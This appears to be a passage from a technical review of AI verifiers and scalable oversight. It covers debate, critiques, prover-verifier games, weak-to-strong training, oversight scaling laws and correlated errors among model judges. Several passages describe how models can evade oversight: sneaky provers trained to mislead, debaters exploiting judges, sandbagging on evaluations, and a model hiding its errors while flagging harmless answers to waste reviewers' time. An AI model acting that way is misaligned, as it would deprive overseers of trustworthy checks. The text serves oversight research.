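Mutator = 1.0 × (Verifier accepts the altered caption) + 0.5 × (Verifier rejects the repaired caption) − 0.3 × edit cost

Repairer = 0.8 × (Verifier accepts the repaired caption) + 0.7 × (the two verdicts differ) − 0.3 × rewriting cost

Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The Verifier has no reward of its own and changes only because it shares its weights with the other two roles. The original caption guarantees a correct starting point, but neither reward depends on checking a verdict against it.

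This arrangement can reward a shared mistake. Suppose the model detects only four of the five mugs. The Verifier accepts "four mugs", the Repairer leaves the caption unchanged, and the Verifier accepts it again. Before penalties, the Mutator earns 1.0 and the Repairer earns 0.8, although the error remains undetected. If the Verifier catches the error and accepts a correct repair, the Repairer earns 1.5 and the Mutator earns nothing.

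Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked for it using labels from outside the loop. On a fixed set of examples, the Verifier's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. The share of complete sequences with a real error, a correct diagnosis, a faithful repair and a correct final verdict rose from 40.8% to 64.2%. The loop therefore improved the model overall, although more than a third of its sequences still failed at least one of these conditions.

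Training on planted errors that varied as the model learned raised average accuracy on four tests of detailed caption matching from 83.2% to 86.9%. With the same captions, training on a fixed set of planted errors reached 85.0%, and training on a larger model's judgments reached 86.3%. Varying the errors thus seems useful, but it beat training on the larger model's judgments by only 0.6 points.

The model improved at a particular kind of caption checking, but the improvement did not extend to ViVerBench. Over three training runs, the average score there fell from 55.2% to 53.1%, which is close to guessing. PROVE plants errors in objects, attributes, counts and relations, while ViVerBench covers a much wider range.

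### From planted errors to natural ones

Huang and colleagues also tested PROVE on kinds of error left out of its training. When they excluded errors in objects, attributes or relations, the model kept about half of its usual gain on the excluded kind. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to new kinds of error, but these were also small changes to a caption.

The clearest test on natural visual errors comes from image generation. Zhang and colleagues had OmniVerifier-7B check pictures made by two generators, Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1. If it found a mismatch with the prompt, it wrote an edit instruction, such as changing an object's colour, and the generator edited the picture. The loop continued until OmniVerifier-7B approved the result or the generator had made ten edits. The untrained checker in the table is the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same loop.

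| Generator and benchmark | No checking | Untrained checker | OmniVerifier-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, T2I-ReasonBench | 55.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-Image, GenEval++ | 67.5 | 68.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-Image-1, T2I-ReasonBench | 76.8 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-Image-1, GenEval++ | 68.9 | 69.3 | 72.1 |

Training on planted errors helped with real ones in all four comparisons, but only modestly. The spacing between GenEval++ scores implies about 40 prompts in each of seven categories, so OmniVerifier-7B's lead over the untrained checker amounts to eight to ten pictures. Editing also did better than having OmniVerifier-7B pick the best of ten pictures, and took about half the time.

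OmniVerifier-M1 showed a similar benefit when its boxes marked where the generator should edit. On T2I-CoreBench, a test of complex prompts, it scored 69.0 with an open image-editing system and 80.0 with GPT-Image-1.5, compared with 62.9 and 78.7 for an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in the same role.

In these experiments, however, the checker was a different model from the generator, so they don't show whether training makes a model less likely to miss its own errors. The VQS checker's near-perfect record on planted errors doesn't show this either. The final image scores combine finding an error, describing it and editing it, so we can't tell from them how many faulty pictures the checker approved.

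A direct test would collect a vision-language model's wrong answers and measure how many it accepts before and after training on planted errors. Neither the OmniVerifier papers nor *Perturb, Repair, Verify* reports such a test. In the closest positive result, from Wu and Raghunathan, a text model became better at judging its own solutions to new problems. But that model had trained on its own mistakes, and had learned from complete reference solutions how to find them.

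## Proposals for overseeing strong systems with verifiers

A checker that misses many errors can still be useful if someone else makes the final decision. Several proposals for supervising strong AI systems rely on this idea. The AI supplies criticisms, arguments or test results, and a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, decides. Researchers have tested these proposals mostly on text.

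### Critiques for a human judge

In the simplest version, people see a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to both summarise passages and criticise summaries. People then looked for faults in summaries, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques, and decided for themselves which criticisms were valid.

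With the critiques, people found about 50% more faults, and they found at least one in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques. Some other summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made hard to detect. Readers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of these misleading summaries judged 71% of readers' criticisms valid when readers had critiques and 73% when they had none, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

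This works only if the model can describe the flaw and checking that description is easier than finding the flaw unaided. "There is a fifth mug behind the kettle" meets both conditions. But a model may assign low confidence to the answer "four mugs" without being able to identify the mug it missed.

Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between how well a model spots flaws and how well it states them. They drew two summaries and chose one by two different methods. The first kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model criticise both and kept the summary whose flaw people considered less serious. Choosing by rating gave better summaries, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, choosing by critique did better. The researchers conclude that models may detect flaws they don't state, although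 a rating can also reflect something irrelevant, such as writing style.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Later work extended the method to computer code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that critiques have helped people find flaws in model-written programs, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. For computer agents, the closest test is by Rosset and colleagues, in which human reviewers changed about one in six judgments after reading a verifier's reasons.

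### Debate

A critique can itself be wrong, and the person reading it may not be able to tell. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate each other. Both answer a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

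One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a judge could settle a question too big to check directly. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The correct counts are 15 and 10, so if the debater's counts add up to 26, at least one is wrong. The other debater picks a half with a wrong count and demands that it be split again. After about seven rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

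In theory, ideal debaters could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that computers can solve with limited memory. Irving and colleagues treat this only as an analogy because human judges make mistakes and trained debaters are not ideal.

Debaters might use a similar procedure to settle how many mugs are on the table. They would keep dividing the photograph until they disagreed about one small patch, which the judge would then look at. Irving and colleagues stress that the debaters must not be able to fake what they reveal, so the judge would need to see the real patch, not a description of it.

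In their own experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up that used debate to train an image classifier.

Debates in ordinary language have had mixed results. They have helped most when the judge cannot see the evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate made judges more accurate about stories that they could not read but the debaters could quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found smaller gains, and its tasks included some where nothing was hidden from the judge. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge evidence rather than from exposing lies.

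Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its answer, and the same model in a second role agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which only the model that gave the answer argues. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points.

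The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to confirm this rule, but it suggests checking both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy defended a true claim and the other an opposing, false one. People chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not help, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is encouraging, but people still often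 chose the false claim, and guessing would score 50%.

Models were less consistent judges in the same study. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. This inconsistency matters for plans to use a model judge when people have too little time to judge themselves.

Irving and colleagues intended debaters to be trained, and training has helped in some experiments, including the one reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. A debater can also win with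 an obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. Newer protocols try to limit such arguments.

### Debate about pictures

Few studies have tested debate as a way to supervise vision-language models. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters debate questions about images for two rounds. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, so it received a description of the image from each debater instead of the image itself.

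The models debated only the questions they disagreed on, and each defended its own answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those questions.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

Debate beat the strongest model alone by 5.5 points but beat consultancy with that model by only 0.6. The weaker models gained more, partly because debate gave them a better-informed opponent. In consultancy, most models convinced the judge much more often than they were right, while in debate their success at convincing the judge followed their accuracy more closely.

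The judge could check whether a debater's arguments matched its description of the image, but not whether the description matched the image. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge. The method also can't catch errors that both models make, because if both miscount the mugs as four, there is no disagreement to debate.

If each side had to point to a region of the image, a judge that can see the image could check more. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) suggests this could help. Small models graded images with 84% accuracy when they had bounding boxes and 73% without, although no opponent chose the boxes to win an argument. Marked regions did not clearly help the medical verifiers of Jin and colleagues. A debater could also box four mugs and leave out a fifth, and the other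 side would have to know where the fifth was to point it out.

*Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) has several models make their visual evidence explicit and compare it before they agree on an answer. It still recommends human oversight in sensitive uses because the models can misread the image. *Debate with Images* (2025), which *DREAM* (2026) cites, uses debate to detect deception by multimodal models. These studies don't test debate over a long video or a computer agent's run, where the deciding evidence may be that a step never happened.

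### Prover-verifier games

Another approach trains a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small verifiers to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained provers to write solutions that the verifiers would accept, with "helpful" provers writing correct solutions and "sneaky" provers writing wrong ones. The sneaky solutions expose weaknesses in the verifiers that the next round of training can correct.

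During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions, even though the training used model verifiers. A person still decides whether to accept a solution, so the method depends on solutions that are easy for a small model to check also being easy for people to check.

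However, people became worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions. The same process produces both a model whose honest work is clearer and a model that is better at misleading people, so a developer would have to be sure which one it had deployed. Elasky and colleagues add that these games train for clear reasoning and not directly for true conclusions. For images, clear reasoning is only a partial safeguard, because it can start from a misread diagram.

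### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The supervisor is usually a small model that stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. People still choose what the labels should measure, but no one checks each answer the strong model later gives.

The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant ability and will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. One way to measure this is

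share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Elasky and colleagues credit Burns and colleagues with showing that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

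Whether a student model learns to count mugs correctly from a supervisor's labels depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. If the supervisor misses mugs at random, a capable student may still learn the correct rule. If it always misses half-hidden mugs, the rule "leave out half-hidden mugs" fits the labels better than the correct one does.

Adhikari and Lapata tried a version of this with images, training vision-language models on the blind judge's reasoning and testing each model on a benchmark left out of its training. The average score of LLaVA-1.5, which had not taken part in the debates, rose from 45.3% to 52.1%, and that of LLaVA-OneVision rose from 63.2% to 67.5%. Training on reasoning from consultancy gave 43.4% and 65.0%, so debate produced better training material. However, the judge was weaker than these models only in that it could not see the images. It was more than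 four times their size and belonged to a model family built for reasoning, so some of the gain may come from learning to reason like a larger model.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap between the two sides. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each has an Elo rating for the game, as chess players do, and

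P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability, g, for which the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Below a threshold g₁, a model is too weak to play and extra ability makes no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. In between, its rating rises in a straight line:

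E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

E₁ is the rating at the lower threshold, and α is the number of rating points gained for each point of general ability. Oversight keeps up more easily if α is larger for Guards than for Houdinis.

This held in three of the four games the researchers tested. In debate, stronger Guards judged better, while stronger Houdinis were no more persuasive. The exception was a game in which the Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program. Stronger Houdinis won that game more often because more of their code worked, although their working code was no harder to detect.

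Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed 51% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rate when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game.

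| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but this is barely above the 50% a judge would achieve by picking a side at random. The figures are also projections that assume the fitted lines continue and the steps are independent. The true rates would differ if one supervisor passes its blind spots to the next. The games were simple, and researchers prompted the Houdinis to misbehave. A model that has learned to misbehave may act differently.

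### Training a model to investigate others

People who use a critic or judge have to trust its opinion to some extent. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a 2026 proposal from the AI research lab Transluce, would instead train an overseer to suggest experiments that people can run. The overseer would learn from Python programs that do something to another model, called the subject, and measure the effect. A program might change the subject's prompt, train the subject on new data or alter its internal activity.

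One program tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test. It gives the subject a set of tasks with and without a label that marks them as a safety evaluation, and another model rates the skill of the replies from 0 to 10. The program first prints whether the labelled replies scored more than 1.5 points lower, and then a description of the tasks. During training, the overseer sees the code and the first result and predicts the description. If the first result is "True", it is in effect predicting which tasks the subject sandbags on. In general, the training objective is to predict

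P(next output | program, earlier outputs)

A program can print its results in any order, so the same objective can teach the overseer to reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes. Transluce's central hypothesis is that any well-defined oversight question can take this form.

Transluce plans to collect about 100,000 programs based on experiments in machine-learning papers and run each on about 10,000 inputs, which would give a billion training examples. It would start with about 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single tasks. Next, it would train on about 100 tasks to find out whether learning one helps with others. If that works, it would scale to about 10 million examples and 100 billion parameters, then use reinforcement learning to teach the overseer to find rare behaviours.

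A person would ask a question in plain language, decide whether the overseer's program captures it, and run the code to check the answer. This gives the person information from outside the overseer, which a verdict alone does not. Transluce argues that the training data can never be "wrong", since it comes from running the programs. But many of its example programs use a model's ratings, and running the code again would not reveal a mistake in how that model rates replies. The sandbagging test would also miss a subject that recognises evaluations without the label, because it would do badly with or without it.

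Transluce has not reported results for this proposal. The proposal lists the results expected at each stage if the plan is working, and its sample investigation is hypothetical. Its examples involve text models, so extending it to images would require programs that change pictures or screens as well as prompts.

### Self-checking as part of a larger scheme

Several of these designs use self-checking. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the model that wrote the critiques had also written many of the summaries, and Elasky and colleagues had a model criticise its own output. The critiques didn't have to be right every time, because someone else could test them. In both cases, a weak judge did better with the self-check than without it. A trained image checker could fill the same role by pointing to a suspected fault.

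A less demanding use is triage, in which the model's verdicts decide which outputs people look at first. Earlier experiments reported high false acceptance rates, but supporters can reply that a checker need only be good enough to direct scarce human attention. This is correct in a limited sense, since any verifier that rejects wrong answers more often than right ones will make human review more efficient than choosing outputs at random.

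In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, the permissive verifier flags 206 answers, of which 116 are wrong. Reviewing 206 answers chosen at random would uncover about 82 errors, so triage finds about 40% more for the same effort. With the strict verifier, the same number of reviews would find about 165 errors.

Triage becomes dangerous when people treat unflagged answers as checked. The permissive verifier accepts 794 answers, of which 284 are wrong, and no one would review them. Using 50 of the 206 reviews on a random sample of accepted answers would find about ten fewer errors in total, but it would show that more than a third of accepted answers are wrong. Critiques have the same limitation, because a person can test a criticism the model makes but learns little when it makes none. This matters more when the critic is the same model as the generator, or a similar one,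 because it may have missed the same thing.

Some of these experiments included attempts to mislead the judge, but the researchers had arranged them. Saunders and colleagues had people write the misleading summaries, Carro and colleagues assigned a debater the false claim, Kirchner and colleagues trained provers to fool the verifier, and Engels and colleagues prompted models to defeat their Guards. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Adhikari and Lapata, the models argued for their own answers. None of these experiments used a model that had developed the aim of misleading its judge without being told or trained to.

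A model trying to hide some of its errors could defeat triage even if the verifier had done well on unintentional errors. It would accept the answers containing the errors it was hiding and could flag harmless answers to use up reviewers' time, which would make triage worse than random review. Reviewers might still find the hidden errors by checking a random sample of accepted answers, if they could recognise the errors without the model's help.

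## What makes a check independent

A second check adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. A check is independent of an error if, given that an answer is wrong, the verifier's chance of accepting it doesn't rise because of whatever made it wrong:

P(accept | wrong, cause) = P(accept | wrong)

Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers overall, but 80% of wrong counts when one object partly hides another. If the generator answers "four mugs" because it missed a fifth half hidden behind a kettle, the verifier has an 80% chance of accepting that answer. The overall rate is lower because the verifier accepts other kinds of error less often.

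A verifier can repeat a model's errors because the two share weights or because the picture itself misleads both. Replacing the verifier helps only with errors that come from the model.

Independence isn't enough to make a check useful, since a coin toss is independent of every error.

The cost of dependence is easy to calculate. If two checks each miss a share m of wrong answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

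m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, 300 pass the first check. If the two checks' misses are independent, the second check catches 210 of those, and 90 (9%) pass both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the second check catches only 84, and 216 (21.6%) pass both.

### Measuring shared mistakes

How often two checkers agree is a poor measure of their dependence, because accurate checkers agree mostly by both being right. Two independent checkers that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no verdicts agree 82% of the time, with both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. Two independent checkers that are each 50% accurate agree only half the time.

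Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the agreement between two models and c_exp is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. CAPA is 1 if the models agree perfectly, 0 if they agree as much as independent models would, and negative if they agree less than that.

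For multiple-choice questions, the two quantities are

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o), summed over the options o

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to an option, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct one. The first part of c_exp covers cases where both models pick the correct option. The second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong one.

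Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with complete confidence. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they fail on the same 20 questions and choose the same wrong options, CAPA is 1. If they fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong options, it is 0.42. If they fail on different questions, it is −0.15. An older measure, error consistency, would be 1 whenever the models fail on the same questions, even if they choose different wrong options.

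### Judges and similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

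The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84, but part of that reflects accuracy, because better models tend to be more like capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. Barring a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to remove the bias. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

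Similarity also seems to limit what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models, the student gained more on tasks where its errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. This relationship was much weaker, though still significant, after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy.

These results are more worrying because better models seem to make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two benchmarks, measuring each one only against models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models had more similar errors, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

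*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and also found pairs of models that almost always agreed when both were wrong. A Llama vision-language model and a text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The vision-language model builds on a related language model, so using one to check the other would add little independence on questions like these. Two models from Google and Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, so using models from different developers does not guarantee different mistakes.

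### How much a panel of judges is worth

A developer might hope to solve the problem with more judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges the developer adds, this number stays below 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those items came from judges seeing a contradiction that wasn't there, so the judges also tended to err in the same direction.

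*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, and estimates that they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing the family helped much more than changing the prompt. At the overall average correlation of 0.36, adding more judges would never raise the panel's value above 2.8 independent judges.

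A panel can still be useful, since the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. However, a vote that counts weak models equally with the best one could do worse than that model even if their errors were independent.

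### Stronger models make less visible errors

As models improve, their errors also become harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge their own and each other's answers to about 4,400 text problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare the detection of different models' errors fairly, they used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

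Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of that drop may be because the verifier and the stronger generator come from the same developer's model line. But wrong answers from stronger models were harder to catch in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, whereas stronger models tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

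A better verifier helped least with the strongest generators. On their answers, GPT-4o had only a small advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers than they did with weaker generators. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% as verifiers became more capable.

Judging by their written reasoning, one reason is that the verifiers often checked answers by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. In the hard set, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections.

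Song and colleagues also found, in text mathematics, that a stronger model checks better but makes errors that are harder to detect. Suppose a weak generator gets 600 of 1,000 answers right and a strong one gets 900 right, and the verifier rejects 68% of the weak generator's errors and 17% of the strong one's. The strong generator leaves fewer undetected errors, 83 compared with 128. But the verifier catches only 17 of its errors, compared with 272 of the weak generator's, so the low number of undetected errors is due almost entirely to the strong generator's accuracy. A verifier's false acceptance rate on one model's answers is also a poor guide to its rate on the next model's answers.

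These experiments tested older models using only text, so they did not measure errors in reading images. They still give little reason to expect that scale alone will make self-checks independent.

### Ways to separate the check from the answer

The table compares eight ways to make a check less dependent on the process that produced the answer. The results come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

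| Method | What changes | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The verifier doesn't see the generator's earlier reasoning | Jin and colleagues | Models still accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers |
| Hidden answer | The model solves the question again without seeing its first answer | Jin and colleagues | 79.0% of new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it |
| Criteria written first | The model sets its standard before it sees the output | Andrade and colleagues | Failure detection on web tasks rose from 47% to 71% |
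| Single claims | The checker judges one fact at a time | Heakl and colleagues | Selecting the parser's training records this way led to 96.1% correct answers, against 94.0% when the checker judged whole records |
| Computed answers | A program does the reasoning | Heakl and colleagues | 94.4% of labels were correct, against 76.4% for a majority vote |
| Different weights | Another model does the checking | Jin and colleagues | Each verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own |
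| Environment state | A script inspects the result of the agent's actions | Andrade and colleagues | Script verdicts raised success over repeated attempts by up to 21 points, against 10 for the model's own |
| Human label | A person judges the output | Rosset and colleagues | Reviewers changed 16.6% of their judgments after reading a verifier's reasons |

Using a fresh context and hiding the original answer change what the model is shown, but it still interprets the image with the same weights. Jin and colleagues also turned the fresh attempt into a verdict by comparing it with the original answer. This method accepted 83–95% of wrong answers, depending on the collection, while a plain verdict accepted 68–76%.

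Writing criteria first doesn't change how the model reads the image either. Judging claims one at a time gives a more precise verdict, because the share of confirmed claims can distinguish a record with one error from a record with five, and a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole record can't. But each claim, like a computed answer, still depends on the model's reading of the image.

A verifier with different weights helps more when it is less like the model it checks. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from verifiers from other model families. This fits the findings on panels, where changing the family reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them.

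Scripts and people use outside information, so their errors are less likely to match the model's. Both can still be wrong. Some VisualWebArena scripts were faulty, and reviewers missed some failures. A developer therefore has to test even an independent check for accuracy.

### What planted errors can't reveal

The VQS checker rejected 244 of 247 planted errors, but the medical verifiers accepted most of the errors the models actually made.

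The planted errors were unrelated to anything the model had misread, so the test could not have revealed even strong dependence. The claims were also narrower than most medical answers, and reading one value from a chart is usually easier than judging a diagnosis.

Two other figures from Heakl and colleagues give a rough idea of how the checker handles natural errors. It accepted 94.4% of the parser's claims, but people who rated records from the trained parser found 87.6% of the claims correct. If those figures describe similar records, the checker accepted more than half of the wrong claims (at least 6.8% of all claims, out of the 12.4% that were wrong).

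This estimate is uncertain because the two percentages may come from different records. If the checker judged claims from the parser before its training, when 80.8% were correct, the share would be even higher. Either way, the checker's performance on natural errors looks much closer to the medical verifiers' than its score on planted errors suggests. Where the errors came from may therefore explain more of the contrast than the size of the claims does.

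### An audit a developer could run

An audit should start with natural errors. The developer runs the model on the kinds of input it will receive in use, has people label the outputs, and gives the wrong ones to the verifier unchanged. Collecting errors this way becomes more expensive as the model improves. A model that is right 90% of the time needs about 2,000 labelled outputs to produce 200 errors. If the verifier accepts 20 of those, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%.

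If the correct answers are known, a program or language model can do the labelling, but its labels need checking too. Jin and colleagues had an expert mark 100 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and the expert's marks matched those labels on 98 answers.

The next step is to repeat the cross-judging from the medical experiments, with both wrong and right answers. Suppose model A accepts 70% of its own errors and 50% of model B's. A's errors might be more convincing, but if a third model accepts both models' errors equally often, that becomes unlikely and the 20-point gap suggests own-error dependence. Cross-judging can't expose an error that every model shares, so the labels have to come from outside the panel.

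The developer should then calculate false acceptance separately for each type of task, because an average can hide large differences. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found such differences in false rejection. It tested programs that check mathematics answers by giving them correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One program wrongly rejected 35.1% of answers containing square roots but 4.4% of those with altered spacing. For another program, the figures were 0.2% and 37.2%.

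For a vision-language model, useful categories might include counting, position, small text and partly hidden objects. Broad categories may not separate safe cases from unsafe ones. Jin and colleagues sorted medical questions into seven types, but the false acceptance rates overlapped so much that no type was consistently safe.

Finally, the developer should repeat the audit after each training round, using errors from the newly trained model. The developer should also keep the audit labels out of training. Otherwise, the model could improve on the audited questions without becoming easier to check elsewhere.

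Dependence may change as the generator improves. In a partial run with a 7-billion-parameter generator, Xin found that verifier errors on answers to the same question correlated at 0.657, compared with 0.530 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Differences in question difficulty may explain some of this.

Without a new audit, a verifier that gets worse during training could make the model appear to improve, because it approves more answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its verifier accepts 85% of the right answers. If the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 10% to 30%, three times as many wrong answers pass, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 97% to 92%. But the verifier's overall approval rate rises from 70% to 74%.
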